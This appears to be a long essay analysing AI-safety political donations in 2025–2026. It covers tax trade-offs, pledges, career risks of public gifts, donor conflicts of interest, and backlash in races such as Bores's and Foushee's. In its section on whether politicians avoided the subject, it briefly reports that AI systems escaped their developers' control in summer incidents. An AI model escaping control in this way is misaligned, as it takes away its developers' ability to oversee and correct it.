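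By November 2025, most of Dickens's charitable money was in a donor-advised fund that could not support political groups, so *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025) lists deductible and non-deductible options separately. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, his choice from the deductible list. The group organised protests and letter-writing campaigns about particular bills, employed a full-time lobbyist and had no support from grantmakers. He did not choose a non-deductible option because he had started looking at those groups only in late September and still had too many questions a month later. He liked ControlAI best of them because it was the most open about its work. He considered Bores's and Wiener's state laws far too weak to prevent extinction and wondered whether the two men would sponsor stronger ones in Congress.

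His $40,000 gift complicates the equal-cost argument. If advocacy does three times as much good as research, a donor can give to an advocacy charity and keep her deduction. To justify the lost deduction, a lobbying group then has to do 1.54 times as much good per dollar as PauseAI US, which is harder than beating a well-funded research group by the same margin.

Jeff Kaufman, by contrast, decided to make political gifts his main form of giving. In *Coming Around To Political Donations* he explains that he and his wife normally give through funds, whose staff have more time to find good recipients, but that campaign finance rules prevent this for candidates. He gave to Flynn in 2022, then found no candidate compelling enough until Bores. After that he gave to several others, mostly Democrats, whom people in the field recommended. He does not mention the lost deduction, but he found it "kind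 of depressing" to move further from helping the world's poorest people.

Marcus Abramovitch opposed most political giving. In the comments on *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* (Filan, 2025), he cited a study of House races which, by his reading, found that doubling a candidate's spending added about 4.5 percentage points to the chance of winning. At a typical $3 million per campaign, that is about $670,000 per point, eight times Neyman's launch-day figure for Bores. Abramovitch thought a malaria charity would do far more good than most political spending, but he made exceptions for ballot measures and for candidates of high integrity who were committed effective altruists. He was also more open to giving in primaries than in general elections, so he and Neyman might have agreed about Bores. He said he had partly changed his mind because of a donor who gave to both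 parties in order to lobby their member of Congress about AI.

Other donors care less about the legal form of their donations. *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) describes how a donor sold some OpenAI shares and gave away about $360,000. The donor had stopped thinking of their giving as being on behalf of the AI safety community and started choosing projects they were unusually excited about. For such a donor, the advantage of giving as an individual is the freedom to back unpopular ideas, and a charity can be as good a recipient as a campaign.

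### Do political gifts count towards a pledge?

Members of Giving What We Can promise to give away at least a tenth of their income. According to the organisation's *What organisations or charities ‘count’ towards a giving pledge?*, a member may give to an advocacy or lobbying group that is not a charity, provided they sincerely believe that giving to it is the most effective way to improve others' lives.

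The guidance does not mention candidates or PACs. Members pledge the money to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it", according to a member who quotes the pledge in *Can the most effective charities be political?*. A campaign committee is an organisation, so a member could reasonably count a gift to one toward the pledge if she thought it the best use of her money, but not if she gave out of party loyalty.

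According to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Giving What We Can donors who did not need a deduction gave the group's founder between about $400 and $10,000 each before she had set up an organisation. These gifts allowed her to leave her job.

The pledge fits less well with the equal-cost swap, because it counts dollars given rather than their cost to the donor. A member who earns $1 million and gives $100,000 to charity pays $66,750 after tax. If she instead gives $66,750 to a lobbying group, her cost is the same, but she has given only 6.7 per cent of her income and is $33,250 short of her pledge.

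The legal limits on campaign gifts are high enough for most members to give a tenth of their income. A donor who gave the maximum to every candidate on one blogger's list of recommendations for 2026 would give $64,000, which is a tenth of a $640,000 income.

### What a public gift can cost a career

Anyone can look up who has given to a candidate or PAC. This seldom matters to private employers. But a donor who might work on AI for the federal government could lose the job over an old gift to the wrong party.

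*Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), an unsigned post that Stein-Perlman shared, draws on conversations with about seven people in policy. The career risk is greatest for the roughly 4,000 political appointees, whom the White House screens for loyalty. In one story, someone lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. The law forbids such screening for the 2.4 million civil servants, but the author guesses that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20 per cent harder to join the civil service under the Trump administration. Such donations seem to matter little for technical jobs.

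Nobody has measured any of this. One reader of *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* thought any effect of donating on a career faded very quickly. Another had spoken to government employees who agreed that the administration was illegally checking people's records of support for Democrats.

Neyman turned the problem into a rule by comparing the benefit and cost of giving, both measured in units of the value of Bores's election. In this rule, p is the chance that a donor will try to get a federal job, and r is the good she would do in that job as a share of the good that electing Bores would do.

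A $7,000 gift on launch day was worth about 0.0007 of that unit. Neyman assumed that someone who made it would also support similar candidates in later years, which roughly tripled the benefit to 0.002. On the other side, he saw a 50 per cent chance of an administration that discriminates against donors to the other party. In that case the gifts would have a 20 per cent chance of costing a technical researcher the job, and a 40 per cent chance of costing a policy researcher hers. The overall risk is therefore 10 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for the second. Giving is worthwhile if

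technical researcher: 0.1 × p × r < 0.002, so p × r < 2 per cent

policy researcher: 0.2 × p × r < 0.002, so p × r < 1 per cent

A technical researcher might have a 10 per cent chance of seeking a federal job, in which she would do 3 per cent as much good as Bores would if elected. Her p × r is 0.3 per cent, far below 2 per cent, so she should give. A policy researcher with the same r but a 50 per cent chance of seeking such a job has a p × r of 1.5 per cent, so she should not. Neyman thought that 0.1 or 0.2 per cent was typical for technical researchers, and that many policy researchers faced a close call. Someone who has recently given to Democrats has already done much of the damage to their federal job prospects, and someone who could not bear to work for the administration has little to lose.

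The rule sets the limits too high for a single gift, because the 0.002 includes gifts the donor has not yet made. If she gives only to Bores on launch day, the limits fall to 0.7 and 0.35 per cent. By April 2026, when Neyman thought $3,500 would add slightly more than 0.01 percentage points to Bores's chances, the limits for that one gift were about 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. A typical technical researcher was then close to the limits, unless a win had become much more valuable.

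Small gifts can be the worst choice, because halving a gift halves its benefit but still leaves the donor's name in the records. Campaigns don't have to name people who give less than about $200 in total, but online platforms such as ActBlue, which handles most gifts to Democrats, report every gift they pass on. In *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, Filan reports hearing from several people that others had accidentally ruled themselves out of AI policy jobs by giving less than $10.

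| Size of gift | Technical researcher should give if p × r is below | Policy researcher should give if p × r is below |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | 2% | 1% |
| $3,500 | 1% | 0.5% |
| $1,000 | 0.29% | 0.14% |
| $250 | 0.07% | 0.04% |

Neyman's typical technical researcher should therefore give $1,000 but not $250. Stein-Perlman similarly advises anyone planning to give Democrats less than $1,000 to consider giving either nothing or more than that. The table probably makes small gifts look slightly worse than they are, since according to the unsigned post, small gifts are easier to overcome than large ones.

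That post also argues that too many people hold back from donating. Its author doubts that a government that was choosy about donations would ever need more than about 40 people from the field in crucial jobs, roughly 5 per cent of those qualified. Almost everyone who got a good government job had first spent time becoming known in policy circles, which takes six months to a year. A researcher who isn't doing that gains little by staying neutral in case a job offer comes. The author wrote a quiz to identify the few who should hold back, with a pass mark of 11. A security clearance adds four points, enthusiasm for Trump's agenda adds two, and a known connection to effective altruism or AI safety subtracts one.

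A donor who wants to stay out of the records can give to a 501(c)(4) organisation, but one participant in the discussion of *Considerations around career costs of political donations* estimated that this is less than a fifth as effective as giving directly when the aim is to support a particular candidate. The donor can't ask a friend to pass on the money either, because federal law prohibits giving in someone else's name. Neyman also guessed that green card holders who give to Democrats have a 1 to 2 per cent chance of being denied citizenship as a result.

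### The value of not committing yet

Because a donor can't take money back from a charity or donor-advised fund, keeping some uncommitted lets her respond if a good candidate appears.

One Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that it might have been a mistake to make a legally binding pledge of half their equity to 501(c)(3) charities, the most that the company's match covered. The decision had seemed easy, but the employee now thought political giving could be worth more than the tax advantages and the match together. For that to be true with zero-basis shares and a 1:1 match, a lobbying group would have to do more than 3.7 times as much good per dollar as a charity.

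The employee still had the half that was not pledged. Because the law caps gifts to candidates, even a small part of a large shareholding would cover all the hard money one person could sensibly give. The pledge is therefore a mistake only if super PACs or lobbying groups could have made good use of the pledged half too.

Donors with political goals may value flexibility more. lincolnq (2025), in *Dollars in political giving are less fungible than you might think*, suggests a series of rough multipliers relative to a deductible gift:

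- 0.75 for losing a 25 per cent tax saving
- 1.5 because a 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby
- 2 because a PAC can campaign
- 2 because candidates pay less for advertising
- 3 for giving early

Together the multipliers make an early gift to a candidate 13.5 times as valuable, and lincolnq concludes that putting everything into a donor-advised fund could be a mistake. Most of that total comes from campaigning and timing. For a lobbying group, the first two multipliers give only 1.125. At a top earner's 35 per cent tax saving they give 0.975, which makes the deductible gift slightly more valuable. The multipliers compare ways of pursuing a political goal, so a donor choosing between politics and technical research needs a different comparison.

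Waiting is expensive for a donor who would lose an employer's match. Suppose each dollar of shares she pledges now brings a charity two dollars. If she waits, she has a 50% chance of finding a political gift that does m times as much good per dollar as a charitable one, and otherwise she gives the shares to charity without a match. Ignoring tax, waiting is better if 0.5m + 0.5 is more than 2, which requires m to be above 3. With a 3:1 match, m must be above 7.

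Without a match, waiting usually costs her little, because she can claim the deduction in whichever year she gives. The exception is a year of unusually high income. If her tax saving would fall from 35 to 24 cents per dollar the next year, waiting would cost her 11 cents per dollar, and paying into a donor-advised fund now makes more sense. According to *5 things you’ve got wrong about the Giving What We Can Pledge*, a member with heavy expenses may skip a year and catch up over the next few.

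But donors who wait too long miss good opportunities. One person with political experience told lincolnq that they would rather have $3,000 in October 2025 than $10,000 in the summer of 2026, after the primaries. Waiting can also make a donation to a charity matter less. If other donors will give a group $1 million this year and $10 million next year, once AI company employees can sell their shares, an extra $100,000 adds 10 per cent to its income this year but only 1 per cent next year. One donor who normally gives away half their income considered dipping into savings in December 2025 for this reason.

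### Three donors

The first donor earns $130,000, takes the standard deduction, has $8,000 to give and does not want to work in government. Her employer does not match gifts. Giving all $8,000 to charity would cost her $7,760 after tax, because she can deduct only the first $1,000. Giving $1,000 to charity and $7,000 to a candidate or lobbying group would cost the same. She should therefore give the $7,000 to politics if she thinks it does any more good per dollar there. She should avoid donor-advised funds, because they would save her no tax and she could not later give the money to politics.

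The second is an engineer at an AI company who earns $1 million and has $400,000 of zero-basis shares that she can sell and has not pledged. Her employer will match half of them 1:1. She believes lobbying groups do three times as much good per dollar as research charities. That is below the break-even multiple of 3.70 for matched shares but above the 1.85 for unmatched shares, so she should pledge the $200,000 that her employer will match and keep the rest for lobbying groups. If she thought lobbying did only 1.5 times as much good, she should give all the shares to charity, and at five times she should pledge none. She should give to candidates in cash from her salary, since giving them shares would trigger tax on the gain. The maximum gift to three candidates comes to $21,000 and costs her at most $7,350 in lost tax savings. She has a 10 per cent chance of seeking a federal job and an r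 of 3 per cent, so the risk from having her name in the records is low enough to accept.

The third is a policy researcher at a think tank. She takes the standard deduction, has $7,000 to give and has never given to a candidate. She puts her chance of seeking a federal job at 40 per cent and r at 4 per cent, so p × r is 1.6 per cent. She should not give to a Democrat, and a token $100 would be even less worthwhile than $7,000. Giving to a lobbying group would cost her almost nothing extra in tax and would generally keep her name private. She could also leave the money in an ordinary savings account until her plans are clearer. If her chance of seeking a federal job fell to 20 per cent, p × r would be 0.8 per cent, and a $7,000 gift to a candidate as promising as Bores was on launch day would become worthwhile.

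## Is this money legitimate, and does it provoke a backlash?

Critics of AI safety money often argue both that it is an unfair way to shape the law and that it hurts the candidates it supports, because opponents use the donor's name against them. Either complaint can be true without the other, and they call for different evidence. Fairness depends on who gains influence and how openly, while backlash depends on how voters, politicians and rival donors respond.

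### Rich donors and a question that concerns everyone

Laws on AI will affect everyone, but someone who can give $1 million to a super PAC has far more influence over them than someone who can only vote. Andrabi (2026) argues this from the left in *AI Is the New AIPAC*. Andrabi works for Justice Democrats, a group that backs progressive candidates, and compares AI super PACs with the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby that has spent heavily in primaries. Andrabi makes no exception for the committees linked to Anthropic, writing that each company "tries to convince us they are the good ones" while opposing candidates who promise to take on the AI lobby.

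Safety donors can reply that they are only offsetting the industry's larger spending. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who gave Public First's super PAC $500,000, told Transformer that he wanted to "counteract" as much of the industry's political spending as he could. But by November 2026, the industry's super PACs were no longer outspending their opponents in congressional races. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million of spending by super PACs that want stricter rules and $27.9 million by the industry's. Without the Bores race, the totals would be roughly $25 million and $20 million.

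The reply still holds for lobbying, and probably for state elections, where Meta alone put up $65 million. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all registered federal lobbyists, lobbied for the AI industry in 2025, according to a count by the watchdog Public Citizen cited in Dayen (2026). A donor who pays for a safety lobbyist in Washington can therefore fairly say she is helping the weaker side, more so than a donor to a super PAC can.

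Another reply is that the money pushes in a direction most people favour. In an NBC News poll of March 2026, which Rogelberg cites, 57 per cent of voters said AI's risks outweigh its benefits. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols 2026) cites a June poll in which half of Americans feared that AI would put someone they know out of work. But few Americans seemed to base their votes on AI at that point. It ranked 29th of the 39 issues that Blue Rose Research tested on more than 6,000 people, though no other issue had gained as much in importance.

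In NBC's November exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that larger shares said the same of government corruption and the cost of living.

These polls measure worry, which isn't enough to decide which law to pass. Someone who objects to a data centre near her town may have no opinion on safety audits. The appeal to public opinion also assumes that campaigns tell voters about AI, which they often don't. According to Andrabi, none of the advertisements for Valerie Foushee in North Carolina mentioned AI. They presented her as an opponent of Donald Trump and his immigration enforcement. A vote won by those advertisements was not an endorsement of AI safeguards, even if the voter would have supported safeguards in a poll.

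Hard money is easier to defend because the law caps each gift. Super PACs are exempt from such caps because they are supposed to act independently of candidates, but two that helped AI safety candidates reportedly had ties to the candidates' campaigns. Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener’s super PAC is a dark-money mess* reports that a super PAC supporting Wiener in San Francisco paid some of the same people as his campaign and planned canvassing with the campaign. The FEC allows joint canvassing. In New York, a government accountability group said that the ties between Bores's campaign and Dream NYC, a super PAC whose funders include AI company employees, raised concerns about illegal coordination.

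### Hidden donors

In April 2026 Transformer criticised Public First Action for concealing who pays for its election work. The organisation passes money on to its super PACs while keeping the donors anonymous. Yet its website listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, and its spokespeople regularly accuse Leading the Future of hiding its real aims.

The comparison with that rival was awkward because Leading the Future's own super PAC named all its donors, and Transformer found no other AI 501(c)(4) organisation funding super PACs at the time. But the industry's network was not fully open either. Its affiliate Build American AI had anonymous donors, and the AI company Perplexity, which is barred from spending on federal elections as a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a technically separate entity.

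Cohen, who had given openly himself, told Transformer that Public First Action's arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is legal and common. Transformer also accepted that secrecy by AI developers and secrecy by political donors put different things at risk. A developer might conceal a danger to the public, while a donor conceals an attempt to sway an election.

Anonymous giving can be legal and common and still deprive voters of information they would want. A better defence is that giving publicly can put a donor's career at risk. But a company or a retired investor does not face that risk, and Public First Action could protect researchers who do while still publishing how much of its money comes from AI company employees. The objection has become stronger since April, because by the end of June more than half of the $80 million the organisation said it had raised had no identifiable source.

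A donor who shares this concern can give to the super PACs directly. In the filings that Transformer examined, six people had done so, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic.

### Donors who work for AI companies

Many of the people paying for the campaign for stricter AI rules work for Anthropic, which the rules would cover. Employees of Google and SpaceX also gave millions to campaigns in 2024, but Transformer notes that those gifts were less narrowly aimed at issues central to the donors' industry. Anthropic responds that its employees give "as private citizens".

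Such donors could benefit from funding support for rules their company already follows, such as publishing a safety plan, because these require little change from the company and may burden a competitor. They might also benefit by funding only groups whose demands the company can accept, which leaves groups that want to halt its work without money. The second possibility deserves more attention than it gets because it requires no bad faith. An employee may sincerely believe that moderate rules are best, and her shares give her no reason to question that belief.

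Anthropic's response to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, shows how hard it is to judge a company's motives. The head of the Center for AI Policy remembered Anthropic as mostly opposing the bill, while Rogelberg writes that the company gave tentative support to an amended version. Anthropic could have behaved this way whether it wanted a workable law or a weak one.

The behaviour of OpenAI's employees is some evidence that donors are not simply protecting their employers. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that these employees sided with Anthropic, OpenAI's direct competitor, in their political giving. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million, staff objected and he withdrew the money, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs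 gain ground*. Employees trying to maximise the value of their OpenAI shares would be unlikely to oppose their company's most powerful political ally. Still, rules that bind every leading developer could protect both companies from smaller rivals, so the evidence does not rule out self-interest.

Dayen found a more specific conflict in Congress. In December 2025, House Democrats appointed Foushee as one of three co-chairs of a commission to develop their AI policy. Within three months, Public First's network, which an AI company had helped to fund, was paying for advertisements that supported her and another co-chair, Josh Gottheimer.

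Dayen wrote before Anthropic disclosed that its gifts could not pay for election work. Under that condition, the gifts could not have paid for the advertisements for Foushee, which a super PAC ran, but they could probably have paid for the one praising Gottheimer, which asked viewers to phone him. The condition does not cover gifts from Anthropic's staff. A Public First super PAC may use Dario Amodei's $1 million for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Because the 501(c)(4) organisation does not name its donors, outsiders cannot find out how much of the money behind Foushee's advertisements came from people who work for AI companies.

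### Money from outside the district

Bores wanted to represent part of Manhattan, and many of his donors lived in California. Out-of-state donors can reply that Congress makes law for the whole country. A San Franciscan will live under any AI law that a member from Manhattan helps write, but she can't vote for that member. She can only try to persuade the people who can, and they are free to ignore donors like her, as most voters in both Oregon and Manhattan did.

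Foushee's race is harder to defend on these grounds. Her district includes the site of a proposed data centre near the town of Apex. Hundreds of residents had organised against it and signed an open letter asking the candidates to oppose it and reject money from the industry's super PACs. Unlike Foushee, her opponent, Nida Allam, supported a national halt to new data centres. Allam told a press conference that the AI companies were "so concerned with cleaning up their image" that they had entered the race. Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic super PAC, then spent more on Foushee than any outside group had yet spent on either candidate, and she won by just over 1,000 votes.

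AI was a live local issue on which the two candidates disagreed, and the safety network helped Foushee, who was further from the residents' campaign, with advertisements about other subjects. Foushee did get more votes, and hundreds of signatures are not a majority. But donors who want safeguards against catastrophe may not care where companies build data centres, while the people who live next to one do care and could reasonably feel that outsiders had drowned them out.

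Wiener's case is different, since many of the Anthropic employees who gave to him work in the city he wanted to represent.

### Influence without a public subsidy

Political gifts are easier to justify than charitable ones in one respect. If a research charity uses deductible gifts to publish reports supporting an AI law, taxpayers who oppose the law help pay for the reports. A cash gift to a lobbying organisation or a candidate costs other taxpayers nothing. Anyone who dislikes rich people's influence on policy therefore has an extra reason to object to a tax-deductible think tank.

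This defence is weaker when an AI company employee gives shares to a 501(c)(4) organisation, because she may avoid tax on the shares' increase in value. It holds when she gives shares to a super PAC or a candidate, because she doesn't avoid that tax.

### Leicht's case against concentrated money

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht thinks safety donors should worry more about whether their giving will work than about whether it looks proper. In *The Flood*, published in July 2026, he predicts that if newly rich AI company employees send their political money through the few existing safety groups, they will damage their cause in several ways.

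If a few closely connected groups represent "AI safety", opponents can easily describe them, raise money against them and run advertisements about them. Discrediting a conspicuous campaign costs much less than mounting one, so the more a single network spends, the more resistance it meets. Rival networks also get drawn into the same districts, because when one endorses a candidate, the other wants to deny it an ally in Congress and a success story. The race then becomes a contest about AI, whatever the candidates meant to discuss, and other politicians who see this decide to avoid the subject.

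Concentration also commits the whole movement to one political strategy. Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a nearly 300-page draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in June 2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and made them easier to enforce. In exchange, it would have overridden many other state AI laws, as the industry had long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that, Leicht writes, linked the override to murders and school shootings and ignored the draft's safety provisions.

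Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he does not think it would have passed. He worries about the next legislator who cares about catastrophic risks but disagrees with the safety groups about copyright or state laws. She may conclude that proposing anything new will earn her "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it" from the safety side, which would pressure her to stay quiet.

He proposes that donors build many independent organisations, including some on the right, some that want to halt AI development and some that like technology but want narrow rules for the most powerful systems. A Republican presidential candidate might listen to a conservative donor about AI but refuse to meet anyone from the Democratic establishment, while a left-wing populist might take the danger seriously but want nothing to do with groups close to AI companies. He argues that donors should announce their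 interests before they can sell their shares, so that experienced political staff have time to set up organisations and test messages. Foundations and other established funders could seed the new groups. The donors would have to accept that they could not control the tactics of the people they hired and that safety groups would sometimes fight each other.

Leicht takes seriously the argument for backing only one coalition. Its supporters expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and say no Democrat can build a majority against trade unions, child safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. They conclude that donors should put everything behind the one coalition that can win, or spend their money on malaria nets instead. Leicht answers that they overestimate what additional political money buys. In his account, donors first use money to persuade politicians to care about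 an issue, by finding a message that suits them and giving them enough support to stick to it. Further money mostly goes into trying to win elections, where it achieves much less. He therefore thinks donors should bring the message to every political camp before they spend heavily in any one race.

He does not claim that this is democratic. "I don't like the moral aesthetics here, either", he writes. He argues that the money is coming whatever anyone thinks of it, and that spreading it out does less harm. That is a reason to prefer many channels over few, but it does not address Andrabi's objection to all of them.

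### How opponents used the donors against candidates

There are well-documented cases of attacks on candidates for their donors, and they began before Leicht wrote.

| Candidate | The attack | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina | The AI industry paid to help someone who would write its rules | Her opponent and left-wing groups | Won the primary narrowly |
| Alex Bores, New York | Anthropic and effective altruists control him | Leading the Future | Lost the primary |
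| Scott Wiener, California | Big technology companies, including Anthropic, are behind him | A left-wing local news site | Won the seat |
| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina | An AI super PAC supports her | Democratic advertising | Lost the general election |

An industry super PAC accused Bores of being the industry's own candidate. The Verge Today quotes the super PAC's spokesperson, Josh Vlasto, as calling him "bought and sold by Anthropic", by its investors and by the "Effective Altruist community". A supporter of Bores writes in *Consider supporting Alex Bores* that the group mailed leaflets about "doomers", an insult for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, to Manhattan voters who had never heard the word. Bores dismissed the attacks, saying in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman".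 He rose in the polls while the attacks were running, so his donors' names probably didn't do him much damage.

The attacks on Bores also raise a problem for Leicht's remedy. Several legally separate committees supported him, yet Vlasto described them all as one network of "dark money". Having many organisations does not protect a candidate if those organisations share donors and are active in the same race. Leicht would say that these committees were too alike and that truly different groups would be harder to lump together, but nobody has tested that.

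In San Francisco, the criticism concerned Anthropic's product as well as its money. Wiener's campaign used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to build a site that offered voters a chat with his opponent, Connie Chan. 48 Hills' *Wiener’s racist, sexist Anthropic AI chatbot attacks Chan* (2026) denounced the site as fake and described the campaign as backed by "Big Tech including Anthropic", but Wiener won.

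Buckhout's case differs from the other three because her support came from Leading the Future. By autumn, Democrats across the country were campaigning against technology companies, and industry money was easy to attack. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic".

That goal could eventually cause trouble for safety donors too, because their money often comes from AI companies' employees, as some of Guardrails Alliance's does. Candidates can't fully protect themselves by refusing AI industry money, since a super PAC doesn't need a candidate's permission to spend on her behalf. When a high school student asked Foushee whether she would accept such money, she said nothing. Public First could still have run its advertisements if she had said no.

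Some of the safety network's natural allies also criticize it. A reader of Transformer's article on hidden donors complained that Public First Action backed "MAGA conservatives" against more moderate Republicans, even though those conservatives had no real commitment to AI safety, and that it alienated the left by entering divisive primaries.

### Who provoked whom

Counterspending is also well documented, but in 2026 it hurt the industry more than the safety donors. Adam Kovacevich, a technology lobbyist who followed the New York race, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Leading the Future then attacked Bores, and Public First came to his defence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the attackers had spent $1.1 million and Public First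 had just committed $450,000. By June, Bores's allies had outspent the attackers by more than two to one.

The attack on Bores also helped raise money for other races. Public First Action's organisers told Axios that its surge in donations in late June reflected anger at the industry's super PACs. Hashim and Irwin, writing in October, thought Leading the Future's founders had underestimated how much safety money would be raised to oppose them. By then Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported.

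The backlash Leicht describes is therefore real, but it hits whoever spends first and most conspicuously, which in 2026 was the industry. A safety network that went into 2028 with much more money than its opponents could face the same backlash.

The New York race is also an argument for concentration. Most of the AI safety money spent for Bores came from Public First's network. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argues that this response undermined Leading the Future's plan to intimidate other legislators, and a dozen small organisations with different views might not have managed it. Leicht concedes part of the point, reporting that political operatives preferred the fight to letting Leading the Future gain a reputation for ending careers. He believes they can do better next time.

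### Did politicians avoid the subject?

Leicht wrote in July that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a stand on AI, and that some candidates were refusing to engage with it at all, though he named none of them. His account matches what Neyman's contacts in Washington had said in the spring, so some members probably did keep quiet. But it was a poor prediction of the rest of the year.

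Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns paid for messages about holding technology companies accountable. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements that mentioned big technology companies. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and openly wants Democrats to keep running such messages, so its claim that they win elections deserves some suspicion, though its count of advertisements is easier to trust.

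Politicians also took up the danger of AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI, and his Republican opponent lost. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, so it did not punish everyone who proposed regulation.

Events after Leicht wrote are part of the explanation. Hashim and Irwin attribute the public mood mainly to the summer's incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. Without that news, politicians who now feel safe discussing AI might have avoided it. Also, most of the advertisements linked technology companies to living costs or corruption in Washington, which is closer to the populism Leicht feared than to the safety laws he wanted.

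The threat of industry money also looks weaker than it did. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, won only 10 of its 18 competitive races over the year, according to White. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. White argues that these super PACs have power in Congress mostly because members fear them, and that members now have less to fear.

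### After the November elections

Those who assessed the vote afterwards agree that supporters of AI regulation did well but disagree about why. Stan reports that Public First's spokesman called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks, whose organisation also wants regulation, wrote more cautiously that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected races for Congress.

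Gage reports that all eleven general-election targets of Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, lost. She warns readers to treat this with caution, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most of the targets were Republicans. The eleven targets were ten people, since both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine were Republicans, and the tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat a swing to the Democrats cannot explain.

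These groups partly provide the variety that Leicht asked for. Teachers' unions and Democratic donors help fund them, and they talk more about who controls AI than about catastrophe. But they broaden the coalition only on the left. Public First tried to support both parties, but according to Gage, the Democrats it backed won while the Republicans mostly lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception.

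If AI safeguards become a Democratic cause, a bill will have trouble getting the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. Some evidence suggests that Republicans would rather compete for the issue. The day after the results, Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, urged his party to win the issue back by writing President Trump's AI accord into law. However, one opinion article by a former White House press secretary can't show what Republican members of Congress will do.

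Leicht also wrote, after the New York primary, that many who gave early in 2026 felt their money had gone into a fight that enriched campaign consultants, raised the price of advertising and harmed the reputation of AI money in general. He gave no names or numbers. The regrets on record come from the other side. A spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said that Conway regretted giving to Leading the Future, and the super PAC received no new donations between July and September.

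AI safety groups kept raising and spending money in October. Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new gifts, Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First sent another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener. Some early donors may well have stopped giving while others replaced them. Leading the Future has promised a "multi-cycle effort", so the donors who stay can expect to face it again in 2028.
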